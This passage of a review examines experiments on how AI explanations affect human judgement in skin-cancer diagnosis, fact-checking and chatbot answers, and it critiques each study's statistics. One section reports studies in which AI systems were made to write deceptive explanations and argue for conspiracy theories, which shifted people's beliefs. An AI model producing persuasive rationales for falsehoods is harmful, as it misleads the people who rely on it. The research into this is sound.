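| Diagnosis and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the diagnosis and score alone, the written rationale added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. With the AI right on 10 photographs in 12, the net effect is

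change in accuracy = 0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5 ≈ 2.9 points

The larger loss on the AI's errors was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the overall advantage of 2.9 points was not. By a rough calculation, its margin of error was about 3.5 points either way. People lost more accuracy when the AI was wrong than they gained when it was right, so the rationale did not help them tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. Any overall benefit came from the AI usually being right. If it had been right less than about 58% of the time, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy.

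AI advice mostly helped people recognise harmless moles (nevi), improving their accuracy on these by about 11 points across the four displays. Since half of the photographs showed melanomas, the overall gain implies an improvement of only about 1 point on the cancers. The advice mainly prevented false alarms, although missing a melanoma is the more dangerous mistake.

MIT's press release, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026), reports that laypeople found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The earlier version of the paper supports a narrower claim, that poor text was more convincing than poor pictures. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right and the explanations had low ratings, people did about 12 points better with written rationales than with heatmaps and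 9 points better than with similar photographs. Showing that vague text is more convincing than specific text would require comparing poor rationales with good ones.

### How an accurate observation can mislead

One photograph showed a dysplastic nevus, a mole that looks irregular but isn't cancer. The AI diagnosed melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A layperson looking at the photograph may well agree that the halves differ. But dysplastic nevi can be lopsided too, so the observation does little to support the diagnosis.

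A reader judging such a rationale has to check whether the sign is present and whether it distinguishes one condition from another. The checklist prepared laypeople only for the first check. According to Xu and colleagues, the rationales rarely mentioned absent signs but often relied on faint or ambiguous ones. Looking at the photograph again would therefore seldom have exposed a clear mistake.

The second check can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a doctor and a layperson read the same sentence about a mole's asymmetry and check it against the same photograph. Suppose also that 80% of melanomas and 60% of dysplastic nevi are asymmetrical. If the doctor considers the two equally likely before noticing the asymmetry, she should multiply the odds of melanoma by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, which raises the probability from 50% to 57%. If the layperson also starts at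 50% but assumes that only 10% of harmless moles are asymmetrical, he would multiply the odds by 8 and reach 89%.

### Did doctors resist the AI's errors?

Without AI, the doctors put the right diagnosis first for 11.5% of the photographs. AI advice raised this by about 21 points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the AI's diagnosis and confidence score alone, and 17.7 points when a written rationale was added. Zewe's report that clinicians did best with the prediction alone is based on this difference, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.268). The data are compatible with anything from a 21-point loss to a 4-point gain from adding the rationale.

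When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy changed by only 0 to 2 points, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors relied on their own training and resisted the errors, but the doctors' accuracy of 11.5% had very little room to fall. If a doctor who would have been wrong anyway copies the AI's wrong diagnosis, accuracy doesn't change. Laypeople were choosing between two answers and were right 70% of the time, so the AI's errors could lower their accuracy much more. Counting how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better test of whether they resisted its errors.

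The doctors also made limited use of the AI when it was right. With AI advice, they put the right diagnosis first about 33% of the time, although the AI was right 79% of the time. So when the AI was right, they ranked its diagnosis first in at most 42% of cases. They were more willing to include the right diagnosis somewhere among their three answers, which they did for about 60% of photographs with AI advice and 16% without it. A doctor who treats the AI's answer as one possibility among several is hard to mislead, but also gains less from good advice.

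The medical students are a fairer comparison because they had the same task as the doctors. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they got right answers only on photographs where the AI was also right. The proportion of deferential participants was about 7 points higher among the students (p = 0.037). But this measure partly reflects skill, since someone who knows less dermatology is more likely to meet the definition without any influence from the AI. At 11.5% accuracy, a doctor who ignored the AI would still miss both of two given photographs about 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885). The same problem affects the finding that deferential laypeople had been less accurate on their own (65.8%, against 72.5% for the others).

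Orson Xu, the lead author, told Zewe that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". That is plausible, but the experiments didn't give both groups the same explanation. GPT-4V wrote one kind of text for laypeople and another for readers with medical knowledge, and the diagnoses it explained to each group came from different networks doing different tasks.

The rationales may also have helped doctors recognize when they were likely to be wrong, which is useful because an unsure doctor can refer the patient to a specialist. Doctors who were more confident tended to be more accurate when they had a written rationale (a correlation of 0.49), but confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated without AI (0.08). However, the published p-value implies that the 0.49 correlation comes from only about 26 doctors.

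### Earlier trials with clinicians

An earlier trial tested clinicians who were accurate enough for bad advice to show. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause, and were right 73.0% of the time without AI. They then saw predictions from a standard AI and from one with deliberate biases, such as diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of them also saw heatmaps. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

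| | Prediction alone | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased AI misled trained clinicians, and the heatmaps did not reliably protect them. Their apparent benefit of 2.3 points (before rounding) could easily be chance. This suggests that medical training does not make people immune to an AI's mistakes, though the trial can't show how a written rationale would have changed the result.

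Heatmaps have added little elsewhere too. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not significant.

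A heatmap shows where to look but not what is there. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tried to show both by explaining diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms. Their AI checked for features that specialists use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. It then named the features and outlined them on the image. Unlike GPT-4V's text, this explanation gave the actual basis for the diagnosis.

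In the experiment, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, diagnosed the same images in three sessions at least two weeks apart. They worked alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with the diagnosis and explanation. In a follow-up, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists did the last two sessions with a more accurate AI and a simpler display. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that people got right:

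| | 2024 experiment | 2025 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 66.2% | – |
| With AI diagnosis | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| With diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% |

In 2024 the explanations did not significantly improve the specialist clinicians' accuracy (p = 0.34), but they raised their confidence by 12% and their trust in the AI by 18%. The clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often with explanations (79.5% of the time) than without them (77.1%). When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, though this increase could be due to chance.

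The 2025 gain of 2.8 points was significant (p = 0.013), but it amounts to less than half an image per person, out of 16. The researchers suggest that the simpler display helped, because it showed only the explanation in which the AI was most confident. But the two results may not really differ, because rough calculations from the p-values give each a margin of error of about 2 points.

Both experiments also always showed the explanation in the last session, using the same images as before. The researchers cite evidence that radiologists remember medical images poorly, so the dermatologists may not have recognised the repeated images. They could still have improved with practice. Comparing them with a group that saw the diagnosis without an explanation in both sessions would have shown how much practice helped.

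Some trials can't detect the harm explanations do when they persuade people to follow wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations helped people diagnose throat infections, but the researchers showed only correct advice, so an explanation that just made people more likely to follow any advice would also have improved their accuracy.

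### When the evidence looks sound

Specialists can also abandon a correct answer because an AI's answer seems well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 written questions. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks or case reports. They rated whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own answers.

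Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. What they thought of the sources made a large difference:

| | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's right answer after a wrong one | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

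It was sensible for physicians to rely on sources that seemed to support the AI. When most of the physicians who rated a question found such a source, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But because of this reliance, physicians who had been right usually changed their minds when a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

No group saw the AI's answer without sources, so the experiment can't show what the sources added. The researchers also didn't control which sources physicians found supportive. A physician who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to rate the passages as supportive, in which case the doubt explains both the rating and the change of mind.

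### What expertise changes

Xu, quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, says that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. A dermatologist who has already diagnosed a dysplastic nevus expects it to look irregular, so an explanation that mentions asymmetry does little to change that diagnosis. A layperson has the photograph and a short checklist, but doesn't know of another diagnosis that would explain the same signs.

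If this is right, doctors should be easier to mislead when they see the AI's answer before forming their own. Xu and colleagues found some support for this. Among doctors given written rationales, the proportion they classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. With about 19 doctors in each of the eight groups, that is roughly four people. Columbia DBMI calls the doctors "noticeably more likely to defer", but the published abstract, reproduced in Stanford University's *All Publications*, says only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", meaning that people stick too closely to the first answer they see. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. Asking for the doctor's diagnosis first is a reasonable precaution, but these results don't show that it improves diagnoses.

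Expertise has to be relevant to the explanation. At MIT Solve, experts and non-experts responded similarly to recommended rejections, but the experts knew the competition, not necessarily health care. In the 2024 dermatology study, clinicians who were more involved in dermoscopy, the examination of moles under magnification, benefited slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.20). The 2025 follow-up measured years of experience instead and found no relationship with the benefit from explanations (−0.08). Familiarity with the features mentioned in an explanation may matter more than seniority.

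Expertise also affects whether following the AI is a good idea. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that a recent AI diagnosed skin lesions more accurately than readers with less than 3 years of experience, about as well as those with 3 to 10 years, and less accurately than experts with more than 10 years. A persuasive rationale from such a system is therefore more likely to help a beginner than a veteran.

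### What photographs and case descriptions leave out

The photographs that Xu and colleagues used came without the patient's age, sex or medical history. In a clinic, a doctor who suspects Lyme disease can ask about tick bites, and one who suspects melanoma can ask whether the mole has changed. The answers give doctors information that an image-based AI lacks, so doctors might catch more of its errors in a clinic than they would from a photograph. However, the clinicians in the 2023 trial had a description of each patient as well as an X-ray, and the biased AI still misled them.

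Participants also had more time than many doctors do. The dermatologists in the 2025 follow-up had no time limit, and Xu and colleagues excluded only people who averaged more than five minutes or less than ten seconds per image. A busy doctor might skip the rationale or read it instead of examining the patient closely, and the experiments don't show which is more likely.

The participants in these experiments also didn't risk a lawsuit. A doctor who overrides an AI and misses a cancer may later have to explain why they rejected written reasons that were in the patient's file. That could discourage overrides, including correct ones. But a doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis is also responsible for it, which might lead them to check the AI more carefully. An experiment on liability would have to expose participants to some loss if they made a mistake.

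For laypeople, the largest difference between the study and real use may be how rare melanoma is. Half of the photographs they saw showed a melanoma, but most moles that people worry about are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 photographed moles are melanomas, and an AI correctly classifies 85% of melanomas and 85% of harmless moles. It would flag 85 melanomas but also 1,485 harmless moles, so about 95% of its warnings would be wrong. Persuasive rationales for those warnings would send many healthy people to the doctor. The AI would also classify 15 melanomas as harmless, and persuasive rationales for those errors could delay treatment.

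## Checking facts: rationales compared with the evidence itself

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people check claims better by reading a rationale from ChatGPT, in its summer 2023 version, or by reading the source itself. People were about equally accurate with either, and much faster with the rationale. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its rationale did worse than people who had no help.

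### ChatGPT's rationales against Wikipedia passages

Si and colleagues recruited 80 online workers and split them into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection that volunteers and paid writers had written from Wikipedia to fool other people. The first group saw only the claim. The second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant. The third saw the claim with a short rationale in which ChatGPT gave and justified its verdict. The fourth saw two rationales, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth saw the ten paragraphs and the third group's rationale. ChatGPT worked from the same ten paragraphs, and its verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

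The table gives people's accuracy. The overall figures in the last two rows come from the accuracy formula, and the rest are from the paper:

| What people saw | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| Rationale | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Rationales for both verdicts | 73% | 56% | 69% |
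| Passages and rationale | 87% | 43% | 77% |

People took 2.5 minutes to check a claim with the passages and 1 minute with the rationale. They spent about as long on wrong rationales as on right ones. Many said that a rationale looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

With only 16 people per group, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 16 points. The drop from 49% to 35% on ChatGPT's errors is just inside that margin, so it could be due to chance. The 19-point difference between the rationale and the passages is a little less likely to be due to chance. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so the experiment can't show how much of either difference came from the rationale.

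The passages were better than the rationale for telling ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones. People who read the passages never saw those verdicts, yet their answers matched 79% of the right ones and 46% of the wrong ones, a gap of 33 points. People who read the rationale matched 87% and 65%, a gap of 22 points. The rationale made up for this in overall accuracy because ChatGPT was usually right. If people had reacted the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, the rationale would have led to more accurate answers than the passages whenever the AI was right more than about 70% of the time.

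Newer models are well above that level, but their mistakes may also be harder to spot. When people rejected a wrong rationale, 41% of the time they did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A model that writes more coherently would contradict itself less often, so people might catch a smaller share of its errors.

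People who read the rationales also rejected 13% of ChatGPT's correct verdicts. This lowered their overall accuracy by about 10 points, while catching ChatGPT's errors raised it by about 8. They would have scored 78% by accepting every verdict. Nearly half of the mistaken rejections came from guesses or personal knowledge. For example, ChatGPT correctly judged it false that Alcatraz had a music room where prisoners could earn playing time, but one person had toured the prison and thought they remembered such a room.

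People shown both the passages and the rationale took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages, and most said they had relied on them. Compared with people shown only the passages, they were 8 points more accurate when ChatGPT was right and 11 points less accurate when it was wrong, though neither difference was statistically significant. Si and colleagues conclude that the rationale added nothing, but overall accuracy was 77% with both and 73% with the passages alone, which is consistent with a modest benefit.

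Showing people two opposing rationales, a simple form of debate between AI systems, made them more accurate when ChatGPT's ordinary rationale was wrong but 14 points less accurate when it was right. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The supporting rationale repeated this, and the refuting one correctly put him fifth. Neither text contained anything to show readers which rank was correct.

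### One claim in three displays

A rationale can also mislead by leaving something out. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used claims from professional fact-checking websites, including "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics." The AI in the study wrongly judged this claim true, with 73% certainty.

A reader shown just "True, 73%" can compare the verdict only with what they already know. They may find the word "all" suspicious, but the display contains nothing they can check it against.

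According to the rationale, most brands on the shelves use mesh bags containing 20–30% plastic, these bags release billions of plastic particles into each cup, and the particles may harm human health. A careful reader can notice that "most brands" doesn't establish "all tea bags", but the phrase "nearly universal", used to describe exposure, makes the gap easy to miss. The reader also can't see what the sources said about the other brands.

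The AI had drawn on two source passages. Just before the sentence about most brands, the first contains the words "Yes, but not all tea bags." It then describes a brand whose plastic-free bags are made of filter paper. The second mentions another plastic-free brand. One such brand is enough to make the claim false, so a reader who finds either example can reject the verdict without knowing anything about plastics.

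| Display | What the reader can check | What the reader can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Whether it fits what they already know | What the verdict rests on |
| Verdict with rationale | Whether the stated reasons are enough to support "all" | Whether the sources also contain reasons against it |
| Verdict with source passages | Whether the sources support the verdict | Whether the sources are reliable |

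The last cell matters here because both passages came from companies that sell plastic-free tea bags, and so have a reason to exaggerate the danger of competitors' bags and vouch for their own. The passages prove that the AI misread its evidence, but a reader who wanted to be sure about the tea would need a source without a commercial interest.

The researchers generated a second kind of rationale, which explained why the AI was more or less certain. For the tea bags, this one did quote the words "not all tea bags" as a reason the AI was less certain. A reader could therefore find the decisive evidence against the verdict without opening the sources.

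### When the evidence is one click away

Warren and colleagues showed each of 208 people eight claims, along with an AI's verdict on each claim and its certainty in that verdict. The AI, Alibaba's mid-sized model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, was right on four claims and wrong on four, and its certainty was above 50% for two of each. One group saw a rationale for the verdict, a second saw an explanation of the AI's certainty, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. Everyone could click on boxes in the same window to open two short source passages.

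For each claim, people had up to five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. The researchers had first planned to ask whether the claim was true or false. But in early trial sessions, people often read the passages and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to direct attention back to it.

Even with the new question, people used the evidence heavily. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. This is far higher than the share who follow source links in ordinary chatbot answers, perhaps because the passages were short and opened on the same page. People said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the AI's explanation in 52%.

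Explanations reduced this checking. In the group without one, 83% opened every passage, compared with 57% of those who saw a rationale for the verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of its certainty. Their decisions hardly differed, though:

| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Rationale for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

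The three groups made good decisions (using a right verdict or declining a wrong one) 69%, 68% and 70% of the time. Warren and colleagues found that the explanations did not significantly affect how often people used the AI's verdicts, and found no sign that the effect depended on whether the verdict was right. The groups also reported similar trust in the AI (32.0, 33.9 and 33.4 out of 50) and similar confidence in their own decisions.

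The researchers suggest that access to evidence keeps rationales from causing overreliance. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because everyone had access to the evidence. The results also don't rule out some persuasion. People who saw a rationale for the verdict relied on right verdicts 3 points more often than people without an explanation, and on wrong ones 4 points more often. By a rough calculation, each difference has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so the true increase in overreliance could be as large as the 9 points found among the tutors who graded praise.

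The AI's errors were also easy to catch for anyone who read the passages. For example, it marked as false the claim that Lagan Valley was among the least wooded areas of Northern Ireland, although one of its two passages stated this outright. People still used the wrong verdicts 36% of the time. Longer or more ambiguous sources would probably have helped less.

People who open a passage may still judge it badly. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to work out from the writing how reliable a passage was. Some treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source, so a passage with invented figures might have impressed them just as much.

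People who trusted the AI more said they used its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less often (−0.29). Distrust may have led people to check the evidence, and one participant gave that reason. But people rated their trust at the end, so checking the evidence and finding the AI's errors could equally have lowered it.

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026), one of the researchers, interprets the participants' comments as a sign that they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Sun also reports a separate evaluation of two versions of the method for explaining certainty. One version followed more closely the parts of the text that had affected the model's certainty, but people rated the other as more helpful.

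Evidence would probably be less useful with a better AI than it was in the experiment. Suppose an AI were right on 90 of 100 claims, and people accepted its right and wrong verdicts at the same rates as in the experiment. They would use about 66 of its right verdicts and 4 of its wrong ones, and send the other 30 claims for more research. The AI would have been right on 24 of those 30, so most of the extra research would only confirm its verdict.

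### Reasons written to deceive

The rationales so far came from systems meant to give the right verdict. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested what happens when someone deliberately uses an AI to argue for falsehoods. Each of 589 people rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). They then saw feedback from an AI and could change their ratings. Some people saw only a label calling the statement true or false, while others saw an explanation of why it was supposedly true or false. Everyone received both honest and deceptive feedback.

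Comparing labels with explanations nearly isolates the effect of the rationale. Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines, and lowered belief in true ones, significantly more than wrong labels did. Reasons therefore made a wrong verdict more persuasive on questions of fact, whereas the MIT Solve experiment had found no such effect. Being good at reflective thinking didn't necessarily protect people.

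Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones. This may be due to the rating scale rather than lies being inherently more convincing. Someone who rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up by only 1 point after an honest explanation, but can move down by 3 after a deceptive one. Since people tend to have some idea of what is true, deceptive explanations can often move their ratings further. The comparison between deceptive explanations and wrong labels doesn't have this problem, because both push belief in the same direction.

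In a later and larger study, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially shift belief in both directions, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy than after it had argued against it. Later corrections could undo the false beliefs. Everyone heard arguments, so the study can't show how much the reasons added to a bare verdict.

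Danry and colleagues found that people considered deceptive explanations less credible when they were logically invalid, meaning that the reasons seemed to support the conclusion but didn't. They therefore recommend teaching logic and critical thinking.

That would help with only one kind of deception. Suppose a bridge is open and has just passed its inspection, and an AI tells people that it is closed. It might give either of these reasons:

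- "The bridge is a hundred years old and carries heavy traffic."
- "The city closes every bridge that fails its inspection, and this one failed on Monday."

The first reason could be true, but it doesn't show that the bridge is closed, and a reader can see this without knowing anything else. The second would prove that the bridge is closed if it were true, so a reader can only find the lie by looking up the inspection record. A reader trained in logic but without access to evidence might even trust the second explanation more.

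### When people trust themselves more than the AI

People can also fail by giving too little weight to an AI that is usually right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied this with short statements based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true but gave no rationale. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements given a 0.8 were true. People could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer.

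In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. The similar totals hide two opposite differences:

| AI's score | Accuracy from following the AI | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (probably false) | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 (uncertain) | 50% | 62% |
| 0.81 (probably true) | 81% | 79% |

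People added useful information when the AI was unsure, but they did worse than the AI alone when the AI's score was below 0.33 or above 0.69. The participants were members of the public, although Krass (2025) calls them fact-checkers in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. Moehring told Krass that some people overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true.

People responded too little to the AI mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true, and this error was especially common among people who said they hadn't consulted an outside source. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how people combined the AI's score with their own information. Correcting the excess weight people gave to their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave to the AI would have added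 only 0.1. These estimates depend on assumptions about what people knew before they saw the score. Radiologists in another experiment also responded too little to an AI, but Moehring said this was because they undervalued the AI, not because they overrated themselves.

People also put less effort into checking when the AI was confident, even though they didn't fully accept its answers. They spent about 40% less time on a statement with a score of 1 than on one with a score of 0.5.

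A second stage tested whether dividing the cases between people and the AI would get around the problem. When people decided every case with the AI's score in view, accuracy was 72.3%. When the AI decided the cases where its confidence was high and people decided the rest, accuracy rose to 74.9%. Hiding the score in those remaining cases made almost no difference (74.7%), so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing up the cases.

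As AI improves, people lose more accuracy by under-responding to it. Agarwal and colleagues later tried GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which agreed with the answer key on 86.4% of the statements. If people responded to its scores as they had to GPT-4o's, they would be right on only 83.0%. The model's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because the answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined.

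No one in these experiments saw a rationale, so the results don't show whether one would have helped. If a rationale had persuaded everyone to follow GPT-4o, accuracy would have risen by about 2 points at a score of 0.81 and fallen by 12 points at 0.50. In both cases, source passages might suit overconfident people better, since someone who misremembers a fact could notice the mistake by reading them.

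## Chatbot answers: longer explanations, empty explanations and visible contradictions

Chatbots usually justify their answers even when nobody asks them to, and the justification is often much longer than the answer. Longer explanations make people more confident that a chatbot is right without making them better at judging whether it is.

### More words, more confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The researchers measured the model's confidence using the probability it assigned to each option in a multiple-choice question. They then had the model explain the option it favoured. People saw the question, the answer and the explanation, but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

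In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 answers with ordinary explanations. Some judged multiple-choice answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others judged trivia answers from GPT-4o. Participants generally overestimated how often the models were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

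The choice of questions may have exaggerated the overestimation. The researchers picked questions from across the range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. This doesn't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the models' probabilities separated the two much better on the same questions.

In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest version had about nine words and gave only the recommended answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", with no rationale.

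People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. The model had already chosen its answers, so longer explanations couldn't make them more accurate, and they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, people were more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, and the statistical evidence supported there being no real difference.

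Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people used length as a shortcut for judging quality. They also suggest that training may make the problem worse. Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested whether length affects how many errors people catch. They showed 24 people GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions, each with a step-by-step analysis. People caught an estimated 54% of the wrong answers when the text was medium-length, 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long. But only seven answers were wrong, so each length had just two or three, all to different questions. The mistakes in the medium-length ones may have been easier to spot. A better test would show the same wrong answer at several lengths, as Steyvers and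 colleagues did.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

The second experiment also varied how certain the model sounded. People were least confident when the text included "I am not sure", more confident with "somewhat sure" and most confident with "sure". The researchers assigned these phrases regardless of the model's actual confidence.

To estimate the effect of wording that matched a model's confidence, the researchers kept only the judgements in which the phrase happened to match. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This result is promising but simulated, because nobody used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People might rely on such wording more after seeing it work, or they might stop noticing it.

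Matching the wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases. Most participants didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Outside the experiment, someone who recognises a doubtful answer can look it up, ask an expert or leave the question open, so the wording may be more useful than these results suggest.

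### Explanations compared with source links

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured what people did as well as how confident they felt. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional chatbot. The researchers had used ChatGPT to write an explanation for both the right and the wrong answer to each question, and Theta gave the wrong one half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people's final answer matched Theta's:

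| What people saw | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw the answer alone agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right, so the wrong answer often seemed more natural.

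Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Without sources, agreement rose by 11 points when Theta was right and by about 5 when it was wrong. With sources, it rose by 6.5 points when Theta was right and by 8.7 when it was wrong. Averaged across the conditions with and without sources, agreement rose by about 9 points for right answers and 7 for wrong ones, so the explanations did little to help people tell them apart. Without sources, people also rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7).

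Explanations also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. Without explanations or sources, people wanted to follow up on 71% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures fell to about 28%. In a real conversation, a follow-up question is an easy way to discover a mistake, so a satisfying explanation could keep people from finding one.

Sources had a more useful effect. Compared with the answer alone, they raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. But people opened a source for only 26% of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect doubts they already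 had. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and worse ones would probably have helped less.

Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how accurate the AI is. With Theta right half the time, people scored 52.6% with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If an AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, they would score about 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. The scores would be equal if the AI were right about 57% of the time, but that estimate has a wide margin of error.

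The experiment may overstate how much explanations persuade people in ordinary use. Each participant saw some answers with explanations and some without, and 28 wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking an explanation. An answer without an explanation may look suspicious mainly when people can compare it with fuller ones. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) supports this possibility: its participants tended to trust a model's responses whatever kind of explanation came with them, but favoured explained responses when they could compare several.

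### When an explanation contradicts its answer

Three of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Those figures make Brazil's share roughly half, which a reader can work out without knowing anything about South America.

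People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent, a statistically significant difference. People who saw no explanation agreed with wrong answers 73% of the time, so contradictory explanations mostly failed to persuade people and did not turn many against the answer.

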